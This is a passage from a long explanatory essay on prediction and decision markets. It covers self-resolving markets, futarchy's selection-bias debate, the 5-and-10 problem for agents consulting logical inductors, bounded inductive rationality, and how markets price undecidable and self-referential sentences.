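Dai and colleagues also note that with an exact threshold, there might be no equilibrium between the manipulator and the market makers, so they smooth the payout by adding a little random noise, between −ε and ε, to the settlement price. If the price is v above the threshold, with v also between −ε and ε, the expected payout is then 1/2 + v/(2ε). The noise replaces the jump at the threshold with a ramp of width 2ε, as it did for the forecaster's discontinuous opponent.

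On 14 August 2026, Polymarket began settling the five-minute contract on Bitcoin's average price over the final 60 seconds, so a ten-second push now moves the settlement price only a sixth as far. Most signs of manipulation disappeared, and traders did not seem to spread their pushes over the whole minute instead. In the 79 days before the change, 921 accounts that met the same definition of a manipulator made 7.4 million dollars in manipulated windows, compared with 8,000 dollars in an equally long period afterwards. Part of that fall would be expected even without the new rule, because accounts chosen for their past winnings include some that had been lucky. But the pushes also disappeared from Binance's own records, and that evidence doesn't depend on how the accounts were chosen.

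### Betting on who holds the bets

In 2023, traders bet on their own holdings in a market called "Whales vs Minnows". It ran on Manifold, a site where people bet with mana, a currency they could buy with dollars and donate to charity but not cash out. The market would resolve YES if, at the close, traders held at least 10,000 YES shares for every person who held NO shares. The whales were a few people who could buy huge numbers of YES shares, and the minnows were many people with small NO positions.

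The result depended only on traders' positions in the market, not on outside events or the price itself. With 200 people holding NO, the whales needed two million shares, and one more person with a small NO position raised that by 10,000. The whales' purchases also helped their opponents, because buying YES lowers the price of NO. If YES costs 95 cents, NO costs 5, and a newcomer who buys NO could multiply her money by 20 while increasing the number of shares the whales need.

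The minnows won, and one trader lost about 29,000 dollars on the YES side. Manifold refunded him, but he later questioned the refund, saying it could encourage others to take similar risks. Someone else had earlier lost about 6,000 dollars in another self-referential market on the site.

It was a mistake to judge YES's chances by its current share count if the other side could still recruit. Both sides were betting on how many people would join before the deadline, and each person who joined changed that number. As with the Bitcoin contracts, the threshold meant that a small change near the close could affect the outcome as much as all the earlier bets combined.

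### Markets that settle themselves

Some people have proposed deliberately settling a market using its own forecasts, because nobody can check the answers to many questions, such as whether a policy caused a fall in crime or whether a social media post is misinformation. In the simplest design, each share pays its own final price. The payout function is f(p) = p, so every price is self-consistent and the rule does not single out a correct one. A rich trader can push the price wherever she likes, and other traders can't rely on making a profit by pushing it back.

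*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes such a market as a bubble without a fundamental value. It discusses a prediction market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which was correct for 75% of the findings. The replications took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices instead. The traders had expected the replication results to settle their bets, so the market's accuracy doesn't show that paying according to final prices works.

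Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a more careful design:

1. People arrive one at a time. Each has some private information, sees every earlier forecast, and reports a probability once.
2. After each report, the market ends with a fixed probability. If this is 2%, it ends after 50 reports on average.
3. The last report takes the place of the true answer. Everyone except the last k people is paid according to how much her report improved on the one before, as judged by the last report.
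4. The last k people receive a flat fee.

Suppose the forecast was 50% when Ann arrived, she reported 60%, and the last report was 70%. Her payment is

0.7 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.061.

If the last report had been 40%, she would have lost about the same amount. Someone who repeats the previous forecast receives nothing, so a crowd that agrees to report the same number throughout earns only the flat fees.

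The design works because, if Ann reports honestly, the last person can use everything she knew and more. Ann's best guess of the last report is then her own probability. Similarly, today's price in a logical inductor approaches the expected later price.

But Ann also influences the last report, because later people learn from hers. This gives her the same temptation as the expert on the start-up. Two confident forecasts that agree score better than two uncertain ones, so she may gain by exaggerating to make the last person more certain. The k people at the end are there to prevent this by adding information that dilutes the effect of Ann's report. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that her possible influence shrinks exponentially as k grows. For example, suppose the two answers are equally likely at first and each person's private information points to the right answer 70% of the time. By their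 formula, honesty is strictly best for Ann if the last person can draw on at least 14 pieces of information that she doesn't have.

The proof requires several conditions:

- Everyone is rational, cares only about expected payment, and starts from the same probabilities, and everyone knows this.
- Different private information always leads to different forecasts, so that later people can work out what earlier ones knew.
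- Once the true answer is given, each person's information is independent of everyone else's.
- No one's information is close to worthless, and no one's is close to conclusive.

Srinivasan and colleagues point out that most of these conditions are also standard in the theory of ordinary prediction markets. The independence condition is hard to meet in practice, because people who read the same newspapers make the same mistakes. Even when all the conditions hold, the result is only that honesty is an equilibrium. Ann should be honest if she expects everyone else to be, but the result doesn't establish whether she should expect that.

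*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* argues against calling the design a market, since it is closer to a chain of people whose pay depends on each other's answers. This structure prevents the simplest manipulation, in which a rich trader trades enough to set the final price, because each person reports once and nobody knows which report will be the last. If 5 participants in 100 want to push the answer in one direction, there is about a 5% chance that one of them makes the final report.

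The flat fee weakens this protection, because a manipulator among the last k people pays no penalty for a false report. If k is 14 and the market ends with probability 2% after each report, everyone has about a 25% chance of being in that group. Someone who cares enough about the published answer may risk a loss in the other 75% of cases, especially if she can enter under several names. Honest participants also need a reason to believe that others will be honest, and they have a better reason if there is even a small chance that the true answer will come out and settle the bets instead.

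## Conditional contracts when the price decides what is done

A market price can change what a contract pays, as it did for the start-up. It can also determine whether the contract pays at all when someone uses prices to choose between options and the market refunds every bet on the options she rejects.

### Bets with refunds

A conditional contract is a bet on what will happen if someone takes a particular option. Suppose a manager is thinking of hiring a developer called Ana. If he hires her, the contract pays a dollar if she finishes the project on time and nothing otherwise. If he doesn't hire her, buyers get their money back. A trader who buys at 70 cents breaks even on average if Ana finishes on time in 70% of the cases where he hires her.

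The economist Robin Hanson shows in his 2002 slides *Conditional Markets* that traders can build the same bet from ordinary shares. Suppose a share of "the manager hires Ana" costs 50 cents, and a share of "the manager hires Ana and she finishes on time" costs 35. A trader buys one share of the longer sentence and sells 0.7 of a share of the shorter one, so her net cost is zero. If the manager hires Ana, the trader owes 70 cents and receives a dollar if Ana finishes on time, or nothing if she doesn't. If the manager doesn't hire Ana, both sentences are false, and the trader owes and receives nothing. She has in effect bought the conditional contract for 70 cents, and 0.7 is the ratio of the two prices.

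A logical inductor therefore has conditional prices as well, for any pair of its sentences.

Now suppose the manager has two candidates, Ana and Ben, and promises to hire whichever one's contract costs more. The prices then decide which contract settles. A wrong price can therefore prevent the payout that would have shown it was wrong, whereas a wrong price for the paradoxical sentence always led to such a payout.

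### Five dollars or ten

The standard example is the 5-and-10 problem. Every day an agent takes either $5 or $10. Each option has a conditional contract that pays 10 cents for every dollar the agent receives, so the contract for taking $5 is worth 50 cents and the one for taking $10 is worth $1. The agent takes the option whose contract costs more.

Suppose the five-contract costs 50 cents and the ten-contract costs 40. The agent takes 5 dollars, so the five-contract pays exactly what it cost and the market refunds all bets on the ten-contract. The same prices can recur every day because no result ever contradicts them.

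A trader who knows that the ten-contract is worth a dollar can buy it at 40 cents, but she only gets her 40 cents back unless the price rises above 50. Whether she can raise it that far depends on how much money she has. Suppose each trader splits her money between betting that the ten-contract will pay a dollar and betting that it will pay nothing, in proportion to the probabilities she gives them. The price is then the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by their money. Rita has three quarters of the money and gives the dollar a probability of 20%. Paul has the other quarter and is certain of the dollar. The price is

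0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 100 = 40 cents.

In an ordinary market, Rita would lose money to Paul until the price was right. Here both of them get refunds every day, so Rita keeps her three quarters and the agent never takes the 10 dollars.

The ten-contract resembles a truth-teller sentence, whose price can stay near zero forever because a low price makes the sentence false. But a low price only stops anyone from collecting on the ten-contract, without making it worth less.

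### Trying options at random

The usual fix is for the agent to take the less favoured option occasionally. Suppose it does this on a randomly chosen 1% of days. On average, it takes 100 days for the agent to first choose the 10 dollars, and the ten-contract then pays a dollar. At a price of 40 cents, money bet on the contract paying a dollar grows by a factor of 2.5, and money bet on it paying nothing is lost. Rita had bet only a fifth of her money on the dollar, so her share of the total falls from 75% to 37.5%, and Paul's rises from 25% to 62.5%. The new price is 0.375 × 20 + 0.625 × 100 = 70 cents, and from then on the agent normally takes the 10 dollars.

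A single trial was enough in this example, but the agent has to keep experimenting because it can't tell when its prices are right. It now takes 5 dollars instead of 10 on 1% of days, which costs it 5 cents a day on average. If it experimented on 0.1% of days, the cost would fall to half a cent a day, but it would wait 1,000 days on average for the first trial. For some options, such as sending an army across a border, even one random trial may be unacceptable.

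### An agent that consults a logical inductor

A logical inductor's accuracy doesn't prevent this failure. Suppose a program uses the market's prices on day n to calculate its expected payoff conditional on each option, then takes the option with the higher expected payoff. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) credit Garrabrant with pointing out that this method has problems with options the program doesn't take.

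A trader like Rita can cause the trouble if the market-maker's procedure gives her most of the weight at the start. She places orders that keep the price of "the agent takes 10 dollars and is paid for it" at a tiny fraction of the price of "the agent takes 10 dollars". The agent therefore takes 5 dollars, so both sentences are false and their prices tend to zero, as they should. The logical induction criterion constrains each price but not their ratio, which the agent uses to decide. Rita never loses her influence, because her bets about taking 5 dollars are accurate and her bets about taking 10 lose her nothing. A market can thus satisfy the criterion while the agent takes 5 dollars every day.

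This case has an easy solution because "if the agent takes 10 dollars, it receives 10 dollars" has a very short proof. A market that immediately gave every proved sentence a probability of 1 and kept its prices logically consistent every day would get the conditional payoff right whenever "the agent takes 10 dollars" had a positive price. The problem remains when the agent has to learn from experience what an option pays.

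The agent can also experiment without a coin by taking any option whose market price that day is below 1 cent. Suppose the market has learned that 10 dollars is better. Then "the agent takes 5 dollars today" is true exactly when its price is below 1 cent, so it is a paradoxical sentence with a threshold of 1 cent. The paradox resistance theorem implies that its price tends to 1 cent. The proportion of days on which the agent takes 5 dollars keeps returning to about 1%, and no efficient trader can predict which days these are.

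Experiments can mislead an agent when its payoff depends on what others expect it to do. Suppose the agent also receives a bonus of 100 dollars times the market's probability that it will take 5 dollars that day. It would receive about 104 dollars a day if it took 5 on 99% of days, but only about 11 if it took 10 on 99% of days. However, the bonus is already fixed when the agent chooses, and its experiments are unpredictable, so the agent always finds that taking 10 pays 5 dollars more. It settles into taking 10 and loses most of the bonus. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a mistake, since taking 10 does bring in more on each separate day.

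Experimenting also doesn't help when the agent knows something that its predictor doesn't. Suppose the agent sees a coin toss and then chooses between taking 5 dollars and taking 10. After heads, it receives an extra 100 dollars if a predictor who hasn't seen the coin expects it to take 5 after tails. An agent known to take 5 after tails and 10 after heads would average 57.50 dollars. But after tails, taking 5 earns less than taking 10, and after heads, the agent can't change what it would have done after tails. An agent that learns which choice pays best given what it has seen therefore takes 10 both times and averages 10 dollars. Before the toss, it would have preferred to commit to taking 5 after tails.

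### Paying for advice about options

Refunds also affect whether advisers tell the truth. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager choosing between two developers. The market gives Ana a 60% chance of finishing on time and Ben an 80% chance. An expert agrees about Ben but thinks Ana's chance is 70%.

Suppose the manager pays 1,000 dollars times any reduction in squared error that a report produces. If the expert honestly raises Ana's figure to 70%, the manager still hires Ben, and she earns nothing. If she also lowers Ben's figure to 69%, the manager hires Ana, who is less likely than Ben to finish on time. The expert then expects to earn 1,000 × (0.7 − 0.6)² = 10 dollars for raising Ana's figure. She loses nothing by lying about Ben, because nobody will find out whether he would have finished on time.

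Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that no scoring rule removes this temptation in a market where the decision maker always takes the option that looks best. Chen and colleagues extend the result to every decision rule that can give some option zero probability of being chosen. Their proof compares two experts who disagree only about an option that has no chance of being chosen. The payment never depends on that option, so the two experts expect the same payment if they send the same report. To make honesty the best choice for both, the scoring rule would have to give each a strictly higher expected payment for her own honest report than for the other's, which is impossible.

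Honesty becomes possible if the manager gives every option some chance of being chosen and divides the payments by the chance of the option he chooses. Suppose he commits to hiring the market's favourite with probability 99% and the other developer with probability 1%. If he hires the other developer, he multiplies the payments by 100.

- If the expert is honest, Ana has a 1% chance of being hired, and the expert's payment is then 100 times as large. She expects 0.01 × 100 × 10 = 10 dollars.
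- If she lowers Ben's figure to 69%, Ana becomes the favourite, and the expert still expects 10 dollars for her report on Ana. But the manager now hires Ben with probability 1% and multiplies the payment for the report on him by 100. She expects to lose 1,000 × (0.8 − 0.69)² = 12.10 dollars on it.

In general, dividing the expert's score for an option by the chance of taking that option cancels the effect of that chance on her expected payment. She expects the same payment as if the manager could try every option and score every report. This guarantee covers an expert who thinks only about her current report, but an expert who reports several times may still gain by misleading the others first and correcting them later.

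To keep the experts honest, the manager sometimes has to hire the developer he thinks is worse, and he may have to make very large payments when he does. If an expert's report would normally earn 100 dollars, it earns 10,000 when an option with a 1% chance is chosen. His possible loss grows without limit as that chance shrinks towards zero, so a manager with a fixed budget can't make the chance as small as he likes. If the ordinary payments for an option could reach 1,000 dollars and he has 20,000, he must give that option at least a 5% chance.

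He must also keep his promise to obey the draw. Once the market has closed, he would rather hire the better developer, and experts who foresee this have no reason to be honest. Chen and colleagues call the commitment "simply not credible" and think that such markets need a more believable design before anyone uses them.

They also wanted a version in which people trade shares instead of submitting whole lists of probabilities. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) later provided one in *Securities Based Decision Markets*. Its expected payments are the same as in the scoring version, but the actual payments may be distributed differently.

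### The dispute over futarchy

Hanson proposed in 1999 that conditional markets should advise decision makers, and he later used the name futarchy for governing with the help of such markets. In 2025, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that the idea fails because a conditional price estimates how things will turn out if an option *is chosen*, which may differ from the effect of choosing it.

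Suppose a board is deciding whether to fire its chief executive. If he stays, the company's shares will be worth either 100 dollars or 60, with equal chances, depending on sales figures that only the board has seen. Firing him would add 4 dollars in either case. If traders know that the board will fire him only when sales are bad, they will price the shares at 64 dollars conditional on his being fired and 100 conditional on his staying. Anyone who picks the option with the higher price will keep him.

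None of these traders is making a mistake, and every contract that settles pays what they expected. The prices are misleading because his dismissal is evidence of bad sales. In the 5-and-10 problem, nobody has secret information and the choice reveals nothing. The wrong price persists there because the market refunds the bets that would have corrected it. Since the two problems have different causes, fixing one may not fix the other.

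The problem of evidence doesn't depend on markets. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by Anders_H, gives an example in which the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States is 2/7 whichever of two candidates someone installs as president. The chance given that one candidate wins the election still differs from the chance given that the other wins, so correctly priced conditional contracts will make one candidate look safer.

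Hanson had discussed the issue for years as "decision selection bias". In *Decision Selection Bias*, he says that it arises only when the decision uses information that the prices lack. If the board let people who had seen the sales figures trade, or promised to follow the prices and ignore its private information, traders would learn nothing new from its choice. A board that followed the prices would see 80 dollars if the CEO stays and 84 if he goes, and would fire him.

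Dynomight replies that letting the market decide is not enough, because traders can still expect to learn something before the decision. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. When the market closes, an official flips the coin whose contract costs more, pays a dollar a share if it lands heads, and refunds all bets on the other coin. If traders will learn before the close which kind of coin B is, a share of B will either pay a dollar or be refunded, so it is worth nearly a dollar now, although A is more likely to land heads.

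*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that Bolton Bailey set up this market on Manifold and arranged to reveal the truth about coin B a day before the close. Before the reveal, traders priced B far above A, as Dynomight had predicted. But the prices were right by the close, so they would have misled only someone who used them early.

Dynomight then described a version in which even the closing prices can be wrong. Every day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes at once and a 1 in 30 chance that everyone learns the truth about B. The two events are equally likely to come first. Let x be the fair price of B before either happens, and suppose it is above the price of A. If the market closes first, the official flips B and a share is worth 59 cents on average. If the truth comes out first, a share pays a dollar with probability 0.59 and otherwise returns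 x. Therefore

x = ½ × 0.59 + ½ × (0.59 + 0.41x), so x ≈ 0.74.

B costs 74 cents and A costs 60, so an early close leads the official to flip the worse coin. This lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but by the same calculation the official would still flip B if its chance of heads were just 43%.

A reader, So8res, objected that this reasoning fails for the trader whose order puts a coin in first place. Suppose she thinks a coin has a 40% chance of heads, the official will flip it if it costs more than 50 cents, and her order pushes the price to 51. Because she set the price herself, she can't take it as a sign that someone else knows better, and she loses 11 cents a share on average. The objection is right if no news can arrive after her order, but with the daily draw, it can. A trader who buys B at 61 cents loses 2 cents on average if the market closes before the truth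 comes out. If the truth comes out before the market closes, she has a 59% chance of gaining 39 cents and otherwise gets her money back, so the purchase is worth making.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices in both coin markets are badly biased. He blames new information that appears after traders set a price but before someone decides. He proposes setting prices just before each possible decision and including waiting as an option. A contract on "flip B today" is void if nobody flips B today, so later news can't affect it and it is worth 59 cents.

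This seems a good answer to the problem of evidence, at least where the decision maker can control the timing and has no secrets. It doesn't solve the refund problem. If a rich trader held the price of "flip B today" at 30 cents when it was worth 90, nobody would flip B, so she would lose nothing.

Random choice can solve both problems. In "Decision Selection Bias", Hanson imagines a decision maker who rolls two dice and, if both show a one, tosses a coin to decide whether to change a policy. Traders bet on what will happen after a double one. The coin toss doesn't depend on the decision maker's information, and bets on either option may be settled. But one decision in 36 is then random. As a less disruptive alternative, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that the market would have accepted. This should give good estimates of what happens without a change. But a change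 that the market undervalues enough to reject is never tried, so it could be rejected forever.

Dynomight also proves that no payout function can remove the need for trials. Suppose the market refunds all bets when the final price is below some level. Two people may agree about everything that could happen above that level but disagree about what the option would do if someone took it at a lower price. Any payout function gives both of them the same expected return, so it can't make each one bid her own estimate. Chen and colleagues used nearly the same argument about an option with no chance of being chosen. Some readers replied that futarchy needs only the best option to have the highest price, not accurate prices for all of them. This weaker requirement still isn't met in the 5-and-10 problem or the market with the daily draw.

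### Judging only the options taken

In Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's theory, an agent chooses an option each day, estimates the reward for that option only, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define what reward the other options would have given.

The agent gets advice from hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option each day and promise a reward for taking it. Oesterheld and colleagues require two things of the agent:

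- **No overestimation.** In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate on infinitely many days, the agent must have a reason to keep rejecting it. The agent has to test the hypothesis by taking the options it recommends. The hypothesis's record, which is the total reward on test days minus the total it promised, must fall without limit over the days when the agent rejects it.

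An agent that does this for every hypothesis in some class, such as all efficiently computable ones, is a boundedly rational inductive agent.

In the 5-and-10 problem, suppose taking 10 dollars gives a reward of 1 and taking 5 dollars gives a reward of 0.5. One hypothesis always recommends taking the 10 dollars and promises a reward of 1. Every test yields that reward, so the hypothesis's record stays at zero, and the agent may reject it on only finitely many days. After that, the agent's estimate must be 1. Because the agent is not allowed to overestimate, its average reward must also approach 1, so it takes the 10 dollars on all but a vanishing fraction of days.

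Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with a daily auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but can't bid more money than it has. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the reward. Suppose a hypothesis recommends 5 dollars, promises 0.9 and starts with 20 units. Each time it wins, it pays 0.9 and collects 0.5, so it can afford about 50 wins. The hypothesis that recommends 10 dollars pays 1 and collects 1, so once it has 1 unit it can keep winning forever.

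Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance. The total grows without limit, so even a poor hypothesis eventually gets another test, but the average daily amount shrinks to zero, so overestimates can't persist. Rita kept the agent away from the 10 dollars by betting against them at no cost. The auction prevents this because a hypothesis can only bid for its own recommendation and has to pay if the agent follows it.

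Oesterheld and colleagues prove several results about all agents that meet their criterion:

- If an efficient program can identify an option that is sure to pay at least a certain amount each day, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least the average of those amounts.
- The same holds for the average payoff of an option whose payoffs look random to any program with the agent's computing power. Offered a choice between 0.6 for certain and a remote binary digit of π, the agent learns to take the 0.6, assuming that the digits are unpredictable in this sense.
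- Two such agents playing a game against each other can settle into almost any pattern that gives each more than it could guarantee itself with one fixed action. This includes cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. The criterion doesn't determine which pattern they reach.

The auction needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses themselves. It needs more because an agent that meets the criterion can't belong to the class of programs the criterion covers, except in trivial cases.

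The theory also covers a choice that works like the paradoxical sentence. An agent can take 50 cents or a box. The box contains a dollar if the agent's program chooses the 50 cents, and is empty otherwise. An agent that knew what was in the box and always took the better option would contradict itself. The auction agent learns to take the 50 cents nearly every day, because a hypothesis that recommends the box and promises a reward above zero fails every test.

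This agent does badly on regret, which compares each reward with what another option would have paid. The box held a dollar every day that the agent took the 50 cents, but the agent could never have collected that dollar, because the box is empty whenever the agent chooses it. An agent could keep its regret low by using a coin that the environment can't predict. Oesterheld and colleagues don't think rationality should require such a coin, because minimising regret can mean accepting lower rewards.

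Their agent can experiment less often over time, so the average reward it loses to experiments can shrink to zero, whereas an agent that always experiments on 1% of days keeps losing reward. The experiments never stop, though. If a hypothesis predicts the maximum reward for a disastrous option every day and the agent's estimate stays lower, the agent must try that option infinitely often. The theory assumes that each disaster means only a reward of 0 for that day and that another decision will follow.

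## Contracts that nothing outside the market settles

A contract on an option that an agent never takes is never settled, but it would have been if the agent had taken that option. A sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute is a harder case, because a logical inductor gives it a price even though the theorem-prover will never determine what a share of it is worth.

### Sentences that no proof decides

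Suppose φ is a sentence of this kind. If shares paid only when a proof appeared, the market would be forecasting whether φ is provable, and the prices of φ and not-φ would both tend to zero. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, point out that logical induction avoids this by valuing shares in every plausible world. In each of these worlds, as with χ and its negation, a share of φ and a share of not-φ are together worth a dollar, so their prices must approach a total of a dollar even though neither share will ever pay.

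The price of φ can't tend to zero. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader who starts with a dollar and buys one share when φ costs less than 50 cents, another when it costs less than 25, another below 12.5, and so on. She never spends more than her dollar. If the price tended to zero, she would collect an unlimited number of shares, and because φ is never refuted, it would always remain plausible that they all pay. The same argument applied to not-φ shows that the price of φ can't tend to a dollar. The theorems don't determine where in between it settles.

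A dollar is a sensible price for φ and not-φ together if one of them is sure to pay out, but the pair rule sets the same price for undecided sentences, where neither will. Intuitionists, who don't accept "φ or not φ" for every sentence, have no reason to accept the rule. So when the prices of an undecided sentence and its negation add up to a dollar, that isn't independent evidence for classical logic, because the method of valuing shares already assumes it.

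Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also object that the market depends on a formal theory, yet nothing in it explains why anyone should trust that theory. They would like the explanation to be that formal theories make a lot of money on the market. Their other objection is that logical induction doesn't relate the price of "some number has property P" to the prices of instances such as "5 has property P". This is too strong as stated, because each instance implies the general claim, so the limiting price of the general claim is at least as high as that of any instance.

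Logical induction lacks the rule from ordinary probability theory that the probability of "every number has property P" is the limit of the probabilities that the first n numbers have it. For example, the price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" stays below a dollar, even though for every n, the price of "no proof of up to n symbols in Peano arithmetic reaches a contradiction" tends to a dollar. Worlds in which the general claim is false remain plausible because the axioms can't rule out *non-standard numbers*, which are larger than every ordinary number 0, 1, 2, ..., and one of these might stand for a proof of a contradiction.

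### A sentence about its own limiting price

The paradoxical sentence χ is about a price on a specific day, so the theorem-prover eventually settles it. Let Λ be a sentence that is true exactly when the *limit* of its own daily prices is below 50 cents. Arithmetic can express this condition as "for some margin and some day N, Λ costs less than 50 cents by at least that margin on every day after N", and the diagonal lemma guarantees that a sentence referring to its own prices in this way exists.

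The general theorems imply that Λ's price converges. If the axioms proved Λ, the price would tend to a dollar, which would make Λ false. If they refuted it, the price would tend to zero, which would make it true. So if the axioms prove nothing false, they leave Λ undecided, and the theorems then imply that its limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1 dollar. That price is wrong by at least 50 cents, but nobody ever collects the difference because the axioms never settle the contract.

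The paradox resistance theorem doesn't show that the limit is 50 cents, because the traders in its proof need the sentences they trade to be settled. Suppose the limit is 30 cents. Then Λ is true, and a trader who knew this could buy a share of it every day. But worlds in which Λ is false would remain plausible, and her losses in those worlds would grow without bound, so she would not count as exploiting the market.

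If the price of Λ converged to 30 cents, then by the introspection theorem the market would come to assign a probability near 1 each day to Λ costing less than 50 cents that day. Yet it would assign a probability of only about 0.3 to the price staying clearly below 50 cents in the long run. As with consistency, the remaining probability goes to worlds with non-standard numbers, in which the price rises again after more days than any ordinary number can count.

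Garrabrant (2016), in *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, asked whether some logical inductor over Peano arithmetic has accurate expectations of its own limiting prices. A limiting price need not be computable, so the earlier results about prices on particular days don't cover it. Peano arithmetic also can't use the usual proof that prices converge, because that proof assumes the axioms are consistent, and Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Garrabrant's example avoids this problem by adding an instruction to set every price to zero forever if the theorem-prover ever contradicts itself. The instruction never takes effect, but it lets Peano arithmetic prove that the limit exists whether or not the axioms are consistent. Garrabrant left the question of accuracy open and had not thought about it for long.

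An accurate expectation of Λ's limiting price would restrict that price to a range without determining it. Let L be the limiting price. The market then gives a probability of L to the limiting price being below one half and 1 − L to its being one half or more, so its expectation of the limiting price is between (1 − L)/2 and 1 − L/2. If this expectation equals L, then L must lie between 1/3 and 2/3. For example, L could be 0.4 if the market gave a probability of 0.4 to a limit of 0.25 and 0.6 to a limit of 0.5.

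### Settling a bet by playing a game

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh want to bet on sentences like these without relying on axioms. Checking a larger range of numbers each day and revising the payout to match can give the wrong payout forever. For example, the sentence "for some x, for every y, x ≥ y" is false because there is no largest number. But if x and y are limited to numbers up to t on day t, choosing x = t makes the sentence true, so the contract would be worth a dollar every day. Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no computable scheme of daily revisions can converge to the right payout for all sentences with four or more alternating layers of "for some" and "for every".

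Their alternative adapts a game devised by the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. A person who holds a share of "for some x, …" may exchange it for a version about a finite list of values of x that she chooses. With "for every y, …", the person on the other side of the bet chooses the list. They take turns until no "some" or "every" remains, and then a calculation settles the bet. Suppose Vera holds a share of the sentence about a largest number, and Felix has taken the other side:

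1. Vera names 5 and 100. Her share becomes one in "every number is at most 5, or every number is at most 100".
2. Felix names 101. Her share becomes one in "101 is at most 5, or 101 is at most 100".
3. This is false, so Felix wins the dollar.

Felix can always win by adding one to the largest number Vera has named. Checking finite ranges gave the wrong answer because it set the limits on x and y together, while in the game Felix chooses y after seeing x.

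The market matches someone who buys φ at price p with someone who buys not-φ at 1 − p, so a pair still costs a dollar. Each trader places separate orders for each sentence and never wants more shares at a higher price, so a balancing price is easy to find without Brouwer's theorem. Total demand may still jump from positive to negative. If it does, the market has to fill some orders only in part, as it did for the trader with a vertical line in her graph.

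Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's main theorem is that if a computer program can win the game for a sentence against every program on the other side, the price of that sentence tends to a dollar. They argue that otherwise a trader could keep buying shares and use the program to win.

They call the theorem somewhat weak, because it doesn't cover sentences for which neither side has a winning program. One example is "for every program there is a number of steps within which it halts, if it ever halts". The sentence is trivially true, and Peano arithmetic proves it, so a logical inductor prices it near a dollar. But to win the game, Vera would have to name such a number for any program Felix chose, and no program can do this, because doing so would solve the halting problem. Felix can't be sure of winning either, because Vera can always beat him by naming a large enough number.

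A more serious problem arises if Λ is instead about this market's own limiting price. Suppose a program computes the market's prices.

- If the limit is below 50 cents, some fixed day and margin make Λ true. A program that simply names them always wins for Vera, so by the theorem the price tends to a dollar.
- If the limit is 50 cents or more, Felix can answer any day and margin by searching for a later day on which the price is not below 50 cents by that margin. He always finds one, so by the theorem the price tends to zero.

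Both cases contradict themselves. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also state that every price converges, which contradicts the main theorem if the market is computable. A gap in the theorem's proof could explain the conflict. Players may pass while they work out a move, and there is no deadline, so an opponent can avoid paying by passing forever. With a deadline he would have to pay, but Felix would lose whenever his search took too long.

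### A market with no logic built in

Another response to the pair rule is to leave logic out of the market and see which logic the trading produces. This design exists only as an informal 2025 sketch that leaves parts of the market undefined.

The market trades goods priced between 0 and 1 dollar, which need not be sentences, and nothing outside the market has to pay out on them. Traders gain by predicting how prices will move. A trader's order may jump as prices change if the strategy does not fix a single order at the jump, as Kakutani's theorem allows. Traders can also hold contracts on the goods and redeem them at any time for a payment that depends on current prices.

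If one statement implies another, a trader can safely exchange a certificate on the first for a certificate on the second, whatever their prices. For example, a dealer loses nothing by swapping a certificate that pays a dollar if tomorrow is rainy and cloudy for one that pays a dollar if tomorrow is rainy. Negation corresponds to a short sale. Someone who sells a share she doesn't own must set aside a dollar in case its price rises that far, so if the share costs a, her position is worth 1 − a. Shorting that position gives one worth 1 − (1 − a) = a, the same as the original share.

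Other contracts serve as "and", "or" and "if". Suppose good A costs a and good B costs b:

| Contract | Value in dollars | If A costs 70 cents and B costs 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Not A | 1 − a | 30 cents |
| A or B (weak) | The larger of a and b | 70 cents |
| A and B (weak) | The smaller of a and b | 60 cents |
| A or B (strong) | a + b, but at most 1 | 1 dollar |
| A and B (strong) | a + b − 1, but at least 0 | 30 cents |
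| If A, then B | 1 − a + b, but at most 1 | 90 cents |

These are the connectives of a logic that the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz developed, in which a sentence can have any truth value from 0 to 1. If every price is 0 or 1 dollar, the weak and strong versions agree and the logic is classical. At prices in between, the weak version of "A or not A" may be worth as little as 50 cents, while the strong version is always worth a dollar.

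The prices of these contracts don't behave like probabilities. If heads and tails each cost 50 cents before a coin toss, the weak contract "heads and tails" also costs 50 cents, although the coin can't land both ways. A logical inductor would learn to price that sentence near zero. *Infinitesimally False*, an online essay on this logic and truth, recommends reading values between 0 and 1 as degrees of truth for vague statements such as "that box is small". On that reading, "if box A is small, then box B is small" has the value 1 exactly when B is at least as small as A.

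The connectives can't produce every possible contract. For example, they can't produce one that pays 50 cents whatever the prices are, because they always return 0 or 1 dollar when the goods cost 0 or 1 dollar.

Outside evidence can enter this market as a trader. A rich enough trader can hold the price of a good at, say, 20 cents by buying whatever others sell below that price and selling whatever they want to buy above it. A trader with limited funds might eventually fail to hold the price, which makes little sense if the trader represents a robot's camera. The sketch therefore gives this trader infinite wealth relative to everyone else. A theorem-prover can also be such a trader, forcing the prices of arithmetical sentences to follow classical logic and the theorems proved so far.

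### A price for the liar

Tarski's theorem rules out a truth predicate in classical arithmetic, but this market doesn't follow classical logic outside arithmetic. For every sentence φ, we can add a good T(φ), meaning "φ is true", that traders may always exchange one for one with φ, so the two have the same price.

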